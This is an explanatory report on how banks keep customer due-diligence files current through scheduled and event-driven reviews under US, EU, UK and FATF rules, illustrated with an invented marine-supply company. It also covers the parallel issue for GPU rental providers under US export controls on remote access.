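# Perpetual and event-driven customer checks in banking: the evidence and its lessons for GPU rental

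## What do banks check after a customer has signed up?

Firms use know your customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what they want the service for. In banking, laws against money laundering and terrorist financing require these checks in the form of customer due diligence (CDD). The bank identifies the customer and, if the customer is a company, its owners. It also works out what the account is for, and it keeps this information under review for as long as the relationship lasts.

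Banks have that continuing duty because a check at signup describes a customer on one day. Companies change owners, enter new lines of business and start trading with new countries. A bank that never checked again could be judging this year's payments against a ten-year-old description. Banks keep the description current in two main ways. A periodic review re-checks the customer's file on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed. An event-driven review follows a specific event, such as a change of owner or unexpected activity in the account. Many banks are shifting from periodic reviews toward event-driven ones, an approach often called perpetual KYC.

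### One customer, from account opening to a change of owner

Two sisters each own half of Calder Marine Supply LLC, an invented company that sells boat fittings in Maine. In March 2022 they open an account at a US bank, which confirms that the company exists and identifies its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. US banks must collect this information for anyone who owns 25 percent or more of a company, however harmless the customer looks, according to *Customer Due Diligence*, a chapter of the bank examiners' manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US banking regulators. The bank therefore records both sisters. They tell it to expect about $90,000 a month in sales, nearly all from American boatyards, and one monthly payment to a supplier in Norway.

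The bank uses these facts to set a customer risk rating, such as low, medium or high, which determines how closely and how often it will check the customer. FFIEC does not prescribe particular levels, and it warns that a single indicator does not necessarily determine the rating. The bank considers which products the customer uses, what kind of customer it is and where it does business. Calder has a foreign supplier, but its trade is ordinary and its owners are easy to identify, so the bank rates it medium. The bank would probably have asked a high-risk company for more information at the start, such as financial statements, the source of the owners' money, and the names of major customers and suppliers.

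Once the account is open, the bank begins transaction monitoring, which means screening payments for activity that does not fit what it knows about the customer. Here the baseline is the sisters' forecast. In the spring of 2023, Calder's receipts double for two months and the system raises an alert. An analyst sees that boatyards buy more before the sailing season and closes the alert. If the analyst had suspected crime, the bank would have had to send the authorities a suspicious activity report.

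In March 2025, three years after opening, Calder comes up for its periodic review. A bank employee asks the sisters to confirm their addresses, their shares and the nature of the business, and learns that Calder has a new telephone number and a larger warehouse. The bank keeps the rating at medium and sets the next review for March 2028.

A year later the sisters sell 70 percent of Calder to a holding company whose only shareholder lives abroad. That shareholder is now a beneficial owner of Calder, while each sister, with 15 percent, is now below the ownership threshold. With scheduled reviews alone, the bank would not learn of the sale for another two years. But in April 2026 Calder's office manager writes to the bank to add a signatory to the account and mentions the sale.

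The bank treats news of this kind as a trigger, an event or data change that it has decided it must assess for its effect on customer risk. The law can also require a new check. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the US government, since 13 February 2026 US banks no longer have to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account, but they must do so when they know of facts that reasonably cast doubt on what they collected earlier. So the bank carries out an event-driven review. It identifies and verifies the new owner, asks whether the business will change, and learns that Calder will soon be paying suppliers in two more countries. The bank raises the rating to high, records the new pattern of expected payments and schedules Calder's next review in twelve months.

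The bank reviewed the whole file in March 2025, but in April 2026 it could skip the warehouse and the telephone number and concentrate on the sale and what followed from it. The consulting and accounting firm EY recommends this kind of targeted review in *Shatter the hourglass* (2020), arguing that a full refresh requires customers to provide a lot of information unrelated to any change in their risk.

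### Screening, monitoring and updating the file

Calder's bank has been doing three different things, which discussions of "ongoing monitoring" easily run together.

| Activity | What the bank compares | In Calder's case |
|---|---|---|
| Name screening | The names on file against lists of sanctioned persons, lists of politically exposed persons (holders of prominent public office and people close to them) and news reports of wrongdoing | The sisters' names from 2022, the new owner's name only from April 2026 |
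| Transaction monitoring | Payments against the activity the bank expects | The alert over doubled receipts in 2023 |
| Updating the customer file | The recorded owners, business and purpose against the present facts | The scheduled review of 2025 and the event-driven review of 2026 |

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority, AMLA (2026), uses the term "ongoing monitoring" for everything a firm does to keep a clear and current understanding of a business relationship once it has begun. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) has one guideline on keeping customer information up to date and a separate one on monitoring transactions and activity.

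Screening and monitoring both depend on the customer's file. Between the sale and the office manager's letter, Calder's bank could have screened the sisters every day and found nothing, because the person it needed to screen was not in its records. If the expected activity on file is out of date, monitoring will raise alerts over payments that are now normal for the customer and may miss others that no longer make sense. FFIEC warns that an error in the risk rating can have a cascading effect across a bank's other controls.

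Information can also flow from screening and monitoring to the file. Even if the office manager had not mentioned the sale, the first payments to two unfamiliar countries might well have raised an alert, and an analyst who asked about them could have discovered the new owner. FFIEC lists seven possible reasons to review a relationship. Three come from screening or monitoring: unexplained changes in account activity, red flags in suspicious activity monitoring, and the results of searches for negative news. The other four are a change of ownership, a change in employment or business, an inquiry from law enforcement, and the time since the bank's last review.

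This works only if someone passes the alert from one team to another. At most institutions, transaction monitoring and KYC are separate and share little information, according to *The continuous Know Your Customer (KYC) journey* by the consulting firm Deloitte. The monitoring models seldom use what a KYC review has found, such as a customer's new products or revised expected activity. Such a bank might investigate Calder's foreign payments, decide they were not criminal and close the alert without anyone asking whether the sisters still owned the company. EY's *KYC refresh* treats the link between these processes as a precondition for event-driven review. It recommends that, before giving up any scheduled reviews, banks check whether a news or political-exposure alert from daily screening can change a customer's risk rating, and whether out-of-pattern payments can trigger a new review of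 the customer's file.

### The one-, three- and five-year cycle

Banks traditionally review high-risk customers every year, medium-risk customers every three years and low-risk customers every five, but practice varies considerably. EY reports that some commercial banks use intervals of one, two and three years, while Deloitte gives a full range from six months for very high-risk customers to more than five years for low-risk consumers. US rules set no fixed schedule. The European Union (2024) has passed a law setting maximum intervals of one year for higher-risk customers and five years for all others.

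The cycle makes the work predictable, so a bank can plan its hiring. A bank with 5,000 high-risk, 30,000 medium-risk and 100,000 low-risk customers knows it will have 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 reviews a year respectively, or 35,000 in all. According to *The era of always-on compliance for financial institutions*, a March 2026 article by the consultancy Guidehouse, scheduled reviews became central to due diligence because they were "operationally convenient", not because they were good at finding risk.

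Periodic reviews also give a bank evidence that it looks after its customer records. Each review leaves a dated file, and an examiner can read a sample of them. A bank that drops the schedule no longer produces these files and, as Deloitte points out, has to show through audit logs and other records that it was monitoring customers all along. EY adds that banks have long hesitated to abandon traditional controls because they fear how regulators would react. All of these consultancies sell help with moving away from scheduled reviews, so their criticism of the schedule deserves some skepticism. Their explanation of why banks kept it is easier to accept, since completed reviews are about the simplest evidence a compliance department can show an outsider.

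The drawback of scheduled reviews is delay. If a customer is equally likely to change on any day of the cycle, the average delay between the change and the next review is half the interval, or six months for a high-risk customer, eighteen for a medium-risk one and thirty for a low-risk one. The interval usually depends on the rating the customer received at signup, so a customer whom the bank wrongly rated low-risk, or who was low-risk then but no longer is, waits longest for another review.

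Many reviews find little new. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, required banks to update low-risk customers' details at least every five years and everyone else's at least every two. It relaxed the requirement in 2013 after banks and customers complained about the trouble of producing fresh documents, which for low-risk customers had mostly not changed.

### What "perpetual KYC" means in practice

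Perpetual KYC has no agreed definition. *A More Dynamic Approach to KYC* (2024), from KPMG, another large accounting and consulting firm, notes that industry leaders differ widely over the term's meaning and gives "continuous KYC" and "dynamic customer due diligence" as other names for it. KPMG describes perpetual KYC as a move away from scheduled reviews, yet its sketch of a mature system still includes periodic reviews, timed by automated risk scores. Deloitte uses continuous, perpetual and event-driven KYC as synonyms and allows that a bank may make the change "in part or in whole". In stricter usage, event-driven review is any re-check that a trigger starts, and most banks already do some of it. Perpetual KYC is a system that watches data continuously for triggers and uses them to replace most or all periodic reviews.

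By the stricter standard, little perpetual KYC existed in 2023. In a survey by the events company 1LoD, which KPMG cites, about two thirds of firms described their programmes as embryonic, one third reported significant progress, and none chose "mostly implemented". The firms rated themselves, KPMG does not say how many took part, and some will have made progress since. But firms had little reason to understate their progress, so it is probably informative that none chose the top category.

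Banks tend to combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by events. In 2020, EY advised keeping scheduled reviews, often annual, for the highest-risk customers, such as other financial institutions, and relying on triggers for the rest. EY's later *KYC refresh* describes how the mix varies by line of business. Retail banks review high-risk customers yearly and rely mostly on triggers for the others, often with "negative consent", where the bank shows customers their details and treats silence as confirmation. Wealth managers have to meet clients periodically to check that their investments suit them, and they use the same meetings to update the file. Commercial and corporate banks, whose customers have the most complicated ownership, keep the heaviest review schedules and do much of the work by hand.

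Some hybrids also include a backstop review, a scheduled review, usually at a long interval, to catch changes that no trigger revealed. The reason for keeping one is that, as EY concedes, ongoing monitoring cannot always capture every risk event. Calder's bank, for example, heard of the sale through a chance remark in a letter, and a customer with something to hide would have left that remark out.

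How far a bank can safely rely on triggers depends on two quantities. Trigger sensitivity is the share of relevant changes in customers that set off a trigger. Review yield is the share of reviews that lead to a changed risk rating, closer checks, a report to the authorities or the end of the customer relationship. A bank can calculate its review yield from its own records, but sensitivity is much harder to measure because the bank would need to know about the changes its triggers missed.

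### Why companies that rent out GPUs face the same question

Compute providers rent out computing power over a network, including GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence before advanced chips go to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means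 more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement also applies if a data centre starts to serve such a customer after the chips have arrived. If Calder had been renting GPUs on that scale, a sale to a Chinese parent company would have put it in the restricted group, even though its signup record was accurate when the provider made it.

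## Do the rules require reviews by the calendar, by events, or both?

Calder's bank reviewed the company in March 2025 because three years had passed, and again in April 2026 because it had learned of a sale. US law required only the second review. From July 2027, a bank in the European Union will have to review a customer when something relevant changes and also refresh every customer's file within a maximum period. British law requires banks to keep their files current but leaves the timing to them. All three systems follow the same international standard, which sets no interval.

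### The international standard

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. FATF has no power over banks. Countries write its recommendations into their own laws, and FATF then assesses how well they have done so.

Under FATF's Recommendation 10 on customer due diligence, countries should require banks to identify the customer and the beneficial owner, understand the purpose of the relationship, and carry out ongoing due diligence for as long as the relationship lasts. For ongoing due diligence, banks must examine transactions to see whether they fit what the bank knows about the customer, and must keep the information they have collected up to date. FATF's interpretive note adds that banks should do this updating by reviewing existing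 records, particularly those of higher-risk customers. The note doesn't specify how often banks should review records or whether a date or an event should start a review. Recommendation 10 itself does list two events that call for due diligence: a suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing, and doubts about whether the identification data on file are true or adequate.

FATF's *Risk-Based Approach for the Banking Sector* (2014) says more about timing in paragraphs 66 to 69. Its definition of monitoring includes noticing changes in a customer's profile, such as new behaviour or larger sums, which may call for fresh due diligence. Banks should monitor either continuously or when specific transactions trigger it. They should monitor more closely where the risk is higher, and may monitor less often and less intensively where it is lower. They should also write down their criteria for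 sorting customers and deciding how closely to monitor each group.

The phrase about continuous or triggered monitoring is weak support for perpetual KYC, because the passage is mostly about watching transactions. A bank could follow the guidance fully by monitoring every payment as it happens, and still re-check its customer files every three years.

The guidance is also partly out of date. FATF now warns that it does not reflect the February 2025 revision of Recommendation 1, which sets out the overall risk-based approach. FATF made the revision largely because excessive checks were keeping poor and low-risk people out of the banking system. Measures now have to be "proportionate" to the risk, a term that replaces "commensurate". Countries should now allow and encourage simpler checks where risks are lower, whereas allowing them used to be optional. Supervisors should take account of what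 banks already do to reduce risk, so that banks do not over-comply. The revision strengthens the case for waiting longer between reviews of low-risk customers, but banks still have to keep their records current.

### What the US rule says about updating

In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, writes the due diligence rule that banks follow. FinCEN (2016) published the present version in May 2016 and gave banks until 11 May 2018 to comply. The rule created a new general duty for banks to know who owns the companies they serve. It also spelled out the duties to understand the purpose of each customer relationship and to monitor it, both of which FinCEN considered implicit in existing law.

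FinCEN's 2014 proposal would have required banks to conduct monitoring "to maintain and update customer information and to identify and report suspicious transactions". Several commenters objected that this sounded like an order to update every file continuously. FinCEN accepted that the clause could be read that way and rewrote it. The final rule puts the duty to find and report suspicious transactions first, and requires banks to maintain and update customer information only "on a risk basis".

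In the preamble, the explanatory text published with the rule, FinCEN said it was imposing no categorical requirement to update customer information "on a continuous or periodic basis". It wrote that the updating requirement "is event-driven, and occurs as a result of normal monitoring". The rule therefore requires neither perpetual KYC nor scheduled reviews. A bank must act on what it finds during its existing monitoring, but it does not have to search for changes in every customer.

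If the bank finds something that bears on a customer's risk, it must update the file. FinCEN's examples include cross-border transfers for no apparent reason, a large unexplained change in the volume of activity, and signs that a company may have a new owner. The duty also covers customers who opened accounts before May 2018. FinCEN had declined to make banks collect ownership information from all of these older customers at once, so for many of them the bank would not have to ask who owned the company until it found a trigger of this kind.

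This design is weakest at detecting changes of ownership. One commenter told FinCEN that it was hard to imagine how monitoring transactions could ever reveal a change of owner. FinCEN conceded that such monitoring does not usually give much insight into transfers of ownership or control, but it kept ownership within the updating duty to cover unusual cases. In its example, a company's account suddenly sends all its money to an unknown individual, and the bank investigates and discovers that the company has changed hands. Most sales don't cause such an obvious change in payments. When the sisters sold 70 percent of Calder, boatyards kept paying for fittings and the supplier in Norway kept receiving its monthly payment.

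The 2016 rule partly remedied this by requiring a bank to identify a company's owners each time the company opened another account. FinCEN thought this was a convenient time to obtain current information, but the timing had little to do with risk. A company that opened five accounts in a year had to answer five times, while one that kept the same account for twenty years might never have to answer again. Still, after a customer's first account, opening another was the only event that required a bank to ask about ownership when it had no existing reason for doubt.

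Even then, the bank had to verify that the people named as owners existed and were who they said they were, but not that they owned the company. It could rely on the customer's statement about ownership unless it knew of facts that cast doubt on it. FinCEN allowed this because banks generally had no other source, since US states did not collect ownership information when companies were formed.

In August 2020 FinCEN said again that banks did not have to update customer information on a specific schedule, this time in a set of frequently asked questions prepared in consultation with the banking regulators. Updating was risk-based and followed from normal monitoring, and a bank that learned of a relevant change had to update the file and reconsider the customer's risk rating. None of this was new law, and the need to repeat it more than four years after the preamble suggests that banks or their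 examiners had not fully accepted it.

### The 2026 order and the proposal that followed

The requirement to ask about owners at each new account was unpopular from the start, and FinCEN narrowed it in steps. In April 2018 it allowed a bank to reuse the ownership information it held if the customer confirmed it was still accurate and the bank knew of nothing to the contrary. In September 2018 it exempted routine renewals, such as rolling over a certificate of deposit or extending a loan that needed no new underwriting. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, still complained in 2020 that its members often opened several accounts for one customer on the same day and had to reconfirm the owners for each.

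On 13 February 2026 FinCEN gave up the requirement almost entirely. Under FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), an order with the number FIN-2026-R001, a bank has to identify and verify a company's owners on three occasions:

1. when the company first opens an account with the bank;
2. whenever the bank knows of facts that would reasonably call into question the ownership information it holds;
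3. whenever the bank's own risk-based procedures for ongoing due diligence call for it.

The third occasion gives legal weight to the bank's own procedures, which could set a list of triggers, a calendar or both. It is also the least demanding of the three. The bank can rely on the information it already has if the customer confirms, in writing or orally, that it is still correct, and the bank records the answer. If the customer cannot confirm the information, or the bank has reason to doubt it, the bank must identify and verify the owners again.

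FinCEN conceded that asking about ownership at every new account "may generate useful information". It dropped the requirement because it considered the practice increasingly inconsistent with a risk-based approach, and because the administration wanted to cut the cost of complying with federal rules. The order contains no figures on how many changes of ownership banks had discovered by asking at account openings, so the loss of detection is hard to estimate. Banks probably lose nothing by not asking a large corporation that is opening its fourth account in a week, but they could miss a change of ownership at a small company. If Calder's buyer had opened a savings account in the company's name a week after the sale, the old rule would have required the bank to ask who owned Calder. Under the order, the bank can open the account without asking, unless its own procedures require the question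 or it has already heard something about the sale.

Banks may keep the stricter practice, and the order does not change the rest of the 2016 rule. FinCEN stressed in its announcement that banks must still monitor for suspicious transactions and, based on risk, keep customer information up to date.

A government register of owners that banks could consult might have filled the gap. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 provided for one by requiring companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. According to Davis Polk's *FinCEN streamlines CDD requirements, reducing compliance burden for covered financial institutions*, a law firm's note on the order, the register was meant to eventually free banks from collecting the information themselves. But FinCEN narrowed the reporting duty to foreign companies in March 2025 and permanently ended reporting by US companies in August 2026, according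 to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). US banks now have to ask about ownership less often, but they have no national register of domestic companies to consult instead.

FinCEN said in the February order that it expected to revise the rule itself, and on 17 November 2026 it issued a proposal, which is open for comment until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes the proposal, which would write the February relief into the regulation. This would make the relief more durable, since FinCEN can revoke an exception whenever it chooses but needs a new rulemaking to change a regulation. The other two proposed changes carry out an executive order on illicit finance and immigration, and they affect what a bank asks about an owner but not when it asks. One would confirm that banks may ask about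 immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. The other would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller US banks, welcomed the proposal on the day it appeared. Its chairman, Travis Hill, said more flexibility would let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). WilmerHale also approves of codifying the relief, because it thinks repeating the same questions each time a customer opens an account adds little value and much friction. The firm is more cautious about the immigration provisions and warns that Congress, state authorities or a later administration may scrutinise how banks use them.

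FinCEN and the banking agencies are also rewriting the broader rules on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Their April 2026 proposals leave the existing due diligence requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). If FinCEN and the agencies adopt all these proposals as written, the duty to update customer information will stay as it was in 2016.

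### Why US banks kept calendars that the rule did not demand

The one-, three- and five-year review cycle has survived even though FinCEN has told banks since 2016 that they need no schedule. One reason is that FinCEN does not examine most banks. The banking regulators do, and FinCEN's rule sets only the minimum that they enforce. The rule's preamble describes updating as event-driven, but a few pages later it says that nothing in the rule was meant to lower the regulators' expectations or limit their discretion. Several commenters asked FinCEN to delete that statement, arguing that it would undermine the consistency the rule was supposed to bring. FinCEN called its requirements "a floor, not a ceiling" and kept the statement.

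The FFIEC examiners' manual contains support for both event-driven and calendar reviews. It repeats FinCEN's statements that updating is event-driven and that there is no categorical duty to do it periodically. But it also says that banks should review information about higher-risk customers more frequently throughout the relationship, and that each bank's procedures should state when, and by whom, customer relationships will be reviewed. It lists the time since the last review among the reasons for a new one. A bank could meet all of these expectations without reviewing customers on a fixed schedule, but the easiest way to meet them is a table that assigns a review interval to each risk rating, and the manual expressly allows periodic reviews.

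Once a bank has adopted such a table, its own policy can bind it more tightly than the law does. Under the FFIEC manual, examiners check that the bank has suitable written procedures and may then test a sample of customer files for compliance with them. If a bank's policy calls for annual reviews of high-risk customers and a file was last reviewed fourteen months ago, the examiner can see from two dates that the bank has broken its policy. If the same bank had relied on triggers and missed that a corporate customer had been sold, the examiner could find the failure only by learning of the sale from another source.

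Under the manual, examiners should not criticise a bank's individual decision on customer risk if the bank has an effective process for making such decisions and followed it, unless the decision affects the whole programme or comes with bad faith or something similarly serious. That gives banks a reason to prefer procedures they can easily prove they followed, and it is easier to prove that reviews took place on schedule than that staff stayed alert to changes. This is an inference from the examination procedures, and no one appears to have measured how much they influence banks' choices. But it fits what financial institutions told FinCEN while the rule was being prepared. They said that unclear expectations led to inconsistent examinations, which could push firms to spend their resources on legal risk instead of on crime.

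Besides satisfying examiners, scheduled reviews help banks keep track of who owns their customers. FinCEN accepted that payments seldom reveal a change of owner, so banks have to ask customers from time to time or find the information elsewhere. Before February 2026, banks learned of some changes when customers opened new accounts. A bank that takes up the relief and also drops its scheduled reviews will depend on customers volunteering changes, on outside data, or on luck. The order may therefore give a careful bank more reason to keep confirming ownership periodically, at least for companies whose owners are hard to trace from public sources.

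Pressure from examiners may ease. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to focus its supervision and enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, Morrison Foerster reports. One late review of a low-risk customer would presumably count as technical, although a backlog of several thousand might not. The examiners' manual also needs updating to reflect the February order, according to Davis Polk. If supervisors follow the Federal Reserve's proposal, banks will have less to fear from a late review and could lengthen their review cycles. They would still have to document and justify when they review customers.

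### Maximum intervals in the EU, and the British middle course

The European Union, by contrast, is introducing deadlines. Its 2015 anti-money-laundering directive required banks to keep customer information up to date but set no time limit. A regulation passed in 2024 will apply from 10 July 2027. Under Article 26, the time between updates must depend on the customer's risk and may not exceed one year for higher-risk customers subject to enhanced checks, or five years for anyone else. Unlike the directive, the regulation will bind banks in every member state without national laws to put it into effect.

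Article 26 also requires event-driven reviews. A bank must review a customer's information, and update it where necessary, when the customer's relevant circumstances change or when the bank becomes aware of a relevant fact about the customer. It must do the same in any year when another law obliges it to contact the customer about beneficial owners or for certain tax purposes. These duties apply in addition to the maximum intervals, so an EU bank must act on a new trigger even if an earlier one led to a review last month. If five years pass without a trigger, it must still refresh the file.

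The five-year limit is in effect a legally required backstop review, and a fairly loose one. If no trigger reveals a change, a bank that uses the full five years will take thirty months on average to discover it, the same delay as in the traditional cycle for low-risk customers. A European bank that had refreshed Calder's file in March 2025 and rated the company medium-risk could have waited until March 2030 to refresh it again, whereas the traditional cycle for medium-risk customers is three years. The new limits will matter most to banks that hoped to drop scheduled updates for low-risk customers, and to those that review some high-risk customers less than once a year. Dutch banks, which moved toward event-driven reviews together, will have to adapt their systems to the same limits.

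The regulation sets a deadline for updating customer information, but the update need not be a traditional full review. A bank that can confirm a company's owners and activities from reliable outside sources may be able to meet much of the requirement without sending the customer a questionnaire. How much will depend on what supervisors accept as an update, and AMLA has been drafting guidelines on this. A bank with good data could then run something close to perpetual KYC and use the legal deadline to check that it hasn't missed any files.

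The United Kingdom has kept the older approach. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require firms to scrutinise transactions, review existing records and keep due diligence information up to date. Firms must also apply due diligence to existing customers at appropriate times, according to risk, and when they learn that circumstances relevant to a customer's risk have changed. They must consider, among other things, any sign that the customer's identity or beneficial owner has changed and any transactions that do not fit what the firm knows about the customer. The regulations set no review intervals, so a British bank can choose its own schedule, though regulators have fined banks that neglected their reviews.

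| | Deadline for refreshing a customer's file | Events that require a new check |
|---|---|---|
| FATF standard | None, but banks should review existing records, especially for higher-risk customers | The bank suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, or doubts the identification data it holds; national law may add others |
| United States | None | The bank's normal monitoring turns up information relevant to the customer's risk, or the bank learns facts that cast doubt on the recorded owners |
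| European Union, from July 2027 | One year for higher-risk customers, five years for others | The customer's circumstances change, the bank learns a relevant fact, or another law requires it to contact the customer |
| United Kingdom | None, but firms must review records and keep them up to date | The firm becomes aware of changed circumstances that affect the customer's risk |

US, British and EU law all require event-driven reviews, but they differ on whether those reviews are enough. Since 2018 the United States has been removing fixed occasions on which banks must ask about ownership, while the EU has decided to set maximum intervals between reviews as well as event triggers. So a bank that wants to abandon scheduled reviews cannot argue that regulation everywhere is heading that way. If it wants a single policy for customers in New York, London and Frankfurt, it will have to include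 the EU's maximum intervals, which US and British law permit but do not require.

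## How does event-driven review work, step by step?

The laws that require event-driven reviews give little detail on how news of a change should reach the right file or what the bank should do with it then. In Calder's case, an office manager wrote a letter, and someone at the bank read it and saw that it mattered. A bank with 135,000 customers can't rely on that and needs a system that takes in events from many sources, picks out the ones that matter and gives each a review of suitable depth.

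### One name change, from message to record

Pega's *Perpetual KYC introduction*, training material from a company that sells workflow software to banks, follows one event through such a system. An invented customer, Hooper Jones Investments, tells its bank that it is changing its legal name to Platinum Advisory, Inc. The customer's file is current, and the bank has no other review of the customer under way.

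This event starts in the bank's front office, where the customer registers the new name. Other events can start when customer service enters a new address, an outside data provider reports a name change, or the bank's anti-money-laundering staff raise a concern. Deloitte lists many more outside sources, including company registers, watchlists, court records, newspapers and social media, and advises banks to vet each one before relying on it.

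European banks now have official guidance on which sources to use to detect changes in a customer's ownership or status. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) describes the final monitoring guidelines that AMLA published on 2 December 2026. Firms should use company registers and public databases. AMLA considered requiring firms to consult specific registers, but left the choice to them. When a firm has to verify a fact, the customer's own statement is not enough.

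A source is useful for event-driven review only if it shows that something has changed. If a register overwrites the old owner with the new one, a reader sees only the current owner. Abbott Pugh argues that the data must show who holds what interest in whom, the start and end dates, and the source. In the Beneficial Ownership Data Standard, an open format for such data, a change of parent company therefore appears as two entries, one closing the link to the old parent and one opening the link to the new. Abbott Pugh's tool, OpenCheck, publishes changes in this format once a month, so a change waits about two weeks on average to be published, on top of the time the company took to report it.

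The system then has to match the event to the right customer's file. This is easy in Pega's demonstration because the message includes the bank's own customer number, the type of event and the new data. If any of these is missing, the system returns an error. Outside feeds don't include the bank's customer number, so when a register entry mentions a Calder Marine, software has to use the name, address and registration details to work out whether this is the bank's customer or another company with a similar name. A wrong match wastes an analyst's time and may annoy an innocent customer. A missed match is harder to notice because the file stays unchanged, even though the bank has paid for data that include the sale.

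Duplicate records cause a related problem. EY's *Reassessing know your customer refresh* says banks must be able to identify the same customer across business lines and combine its reviews. If Calder had a loan from one division and a card account with another, the bank might record the sale in one file and still list the sisters as owners in the other.

Once the system has identified the customer, a component that EY calls the event hub applies the bank's trigger rules. These rules determine whether an event calls for a review and, if so, at what level. The hub is part of what EY calls an orchestration layer, software that connects the data feeds and the rules to the tool analysts use to handle cases.

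Pega's system puts the name change in a queue and opens a case after a wait that the bank sets. The bank can also set priorities and deadlines for each type of event, and bundle related events. Calder's office manager reported a new signatory and a sale in the same letter, so it would make little sense for two analysts to reply separately. But a long wait delays the discovery of anything serious. AMLA's draft guidelines called for firms to assess the results of their monitoring without undue delay and in order of risk, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*.

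The Hooper Jones case starts at due diligence, skipping the stages in which the bank would normally gather basic data. The system carries over the answers from account opening that are still valid. The analyst collects the new articles of association, screens the new name and answers three questions about the change. A second person then checks and approves the work.

In its demonstration, Pega assumes that every screening match is false, so the analyst can dismiss a whole list in one action. With a real customer, telling true matches from false ones may be the hardest part of the review, and the demonstration doesn't show how long that takes.

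Nothing in the example changes the customer's risk. If the screening or the three questions had pointed to a materially higher risk, the system could have opened an enhanced review with more questions. In guidance updated in March 2026, AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering regulator, describes a case in which the customer's rating does change. A staff member at "Company Y" runs a routine check of public sources and finds that a customer may have become a politically exposed person. The compliance officer confirms the match and updates the customer's risk rating. The company then reviews the customer's information more often and monitors their transactions more intensively.

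The bank also has to decide whether an event-driven review postpones the next scheduled one. Under AMLA's draft, an early review could reset the timetable, according to the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to AMLA consultation on Guidelines ongoing monitoring* (2026), which supports the idea. Resetting is sensible after a full review but riskier after a narrow one, because a bank that checked only a company's new name could then wait another five years before checking who owns it.

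At the end, Pega's system writes the new name to the customer's profile and keeps the case on file. The record shows what changed, when the event arrived and which source it came from. For an examiner, records like this replace the dated files that scheduled reviews used to produce. A bank would do well to log the events its rules dismissed too, because a badly written rule can dismiss events that needed review. In its draft, AMLA allowed firms to close monitoring results automatically only if the analysis had found no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk, and it expected firms to be able to explain their automated tools to the authorities.

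### Which events count as triggers

EY sorts triggers into five groups.

| Group | What has changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The customer's risk profile or use of the account | The customer makes its first payments to a high-risk country |
| Products and services | What the customer uses the bank for | The customer opens another account |
| Policy | The bank's own rules | The bank adopts a new method of rating risk |
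| Reference data | The facts about the customer on file | The customer lists its shares on a stock exchange |
| Related parties | The people and companies connected to the customer | A new beneficial owner appears |

One event can fall into several groups. The sale of Calder brought in a new beneficial owner, and a few weeks later the payments to two more countries could have set off a risk trigger. A bank that treated the sale and the payments as unrelated would probably understand both less well.

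A policy trigger can go off even when nothing about the customer has changed. If Calder's bank decided that marine suppliers were riskier than it had thought, it would have to reassess all of them, perhaps in the same month. Australian law requires this kind of reassessment when a firm changes its own risk assessment and the change could affect its customers' ratings. EY advises banks to estimate how many customers a proposed set of triggers would bring up for review over one, two and three years.

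The products group in EY's 2020 list now has less legal force. Since FinCEN's order of February 2026, US banks usually don't have to ask about a customer's owners when the customer opens a second or third account.

Some changes do not need a review. AUSTRAC tells firms that they need not collect and verify a person's identity again merely because a passport or other document has expired, since neither the person nor the risk has changed. AMLA's draft took a similar position, and the Electronic Money Association welcomed it. If a bank treated every expiry date as a trigger, its event-driven system would work much like scheduled reviews.

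Triggers based on payments also need a threshold. Deloitte recommends comparing a customer's actual activity with what the bank expects and reacting to deviations that represent a material risk. A rule triggered by anything 20 percent above the sisters' forecast would probably send Calder for review every spring, while one triggered only when sales tripled would have missed the doubling in 2023. The lower threshold misses less but produces more reviews that find nothing. EY suggests easing this trade-off by comparing customers with their peers. If all the bank's marine suppliers take in more money before the sailing season, a rise at Calder then gives the bank little reason to review it.

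### From automatic update to customer exit

EY also proposes a range of responses. If an address contains "St." in an outside feed but "Street" in the bank's file, software can update it without human review, which EY calls straight-through processing. A new beneficial owner leads to a maintenance review of part of the file. If a customer's use of the bank's products differs materially from earlier periods, the bank refreshes the whole file. If the bank discovers that a customer works in an industry it refuses to serve, it ends the relationship. EY also allows for responses between these, such as simplified checks, enhanced due diligence and a report to the authorities. Other schemes divide the range differently, and Dutch banks have their own levels of review.

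EY would have rules resolve events automatically by default, with analysts handling only those the rules cannot resolve. Much of the promised saving comes from this, and so does some of the risk, because the rules must distinguish harmless changes from important ones that reach the bank through the same field of the same feed. A new address may be just a different spelling of the same street, or it may show a move from a warehouse in Maine to a mail-forwarding office, which may be the only outward sign that a company has changed hands.

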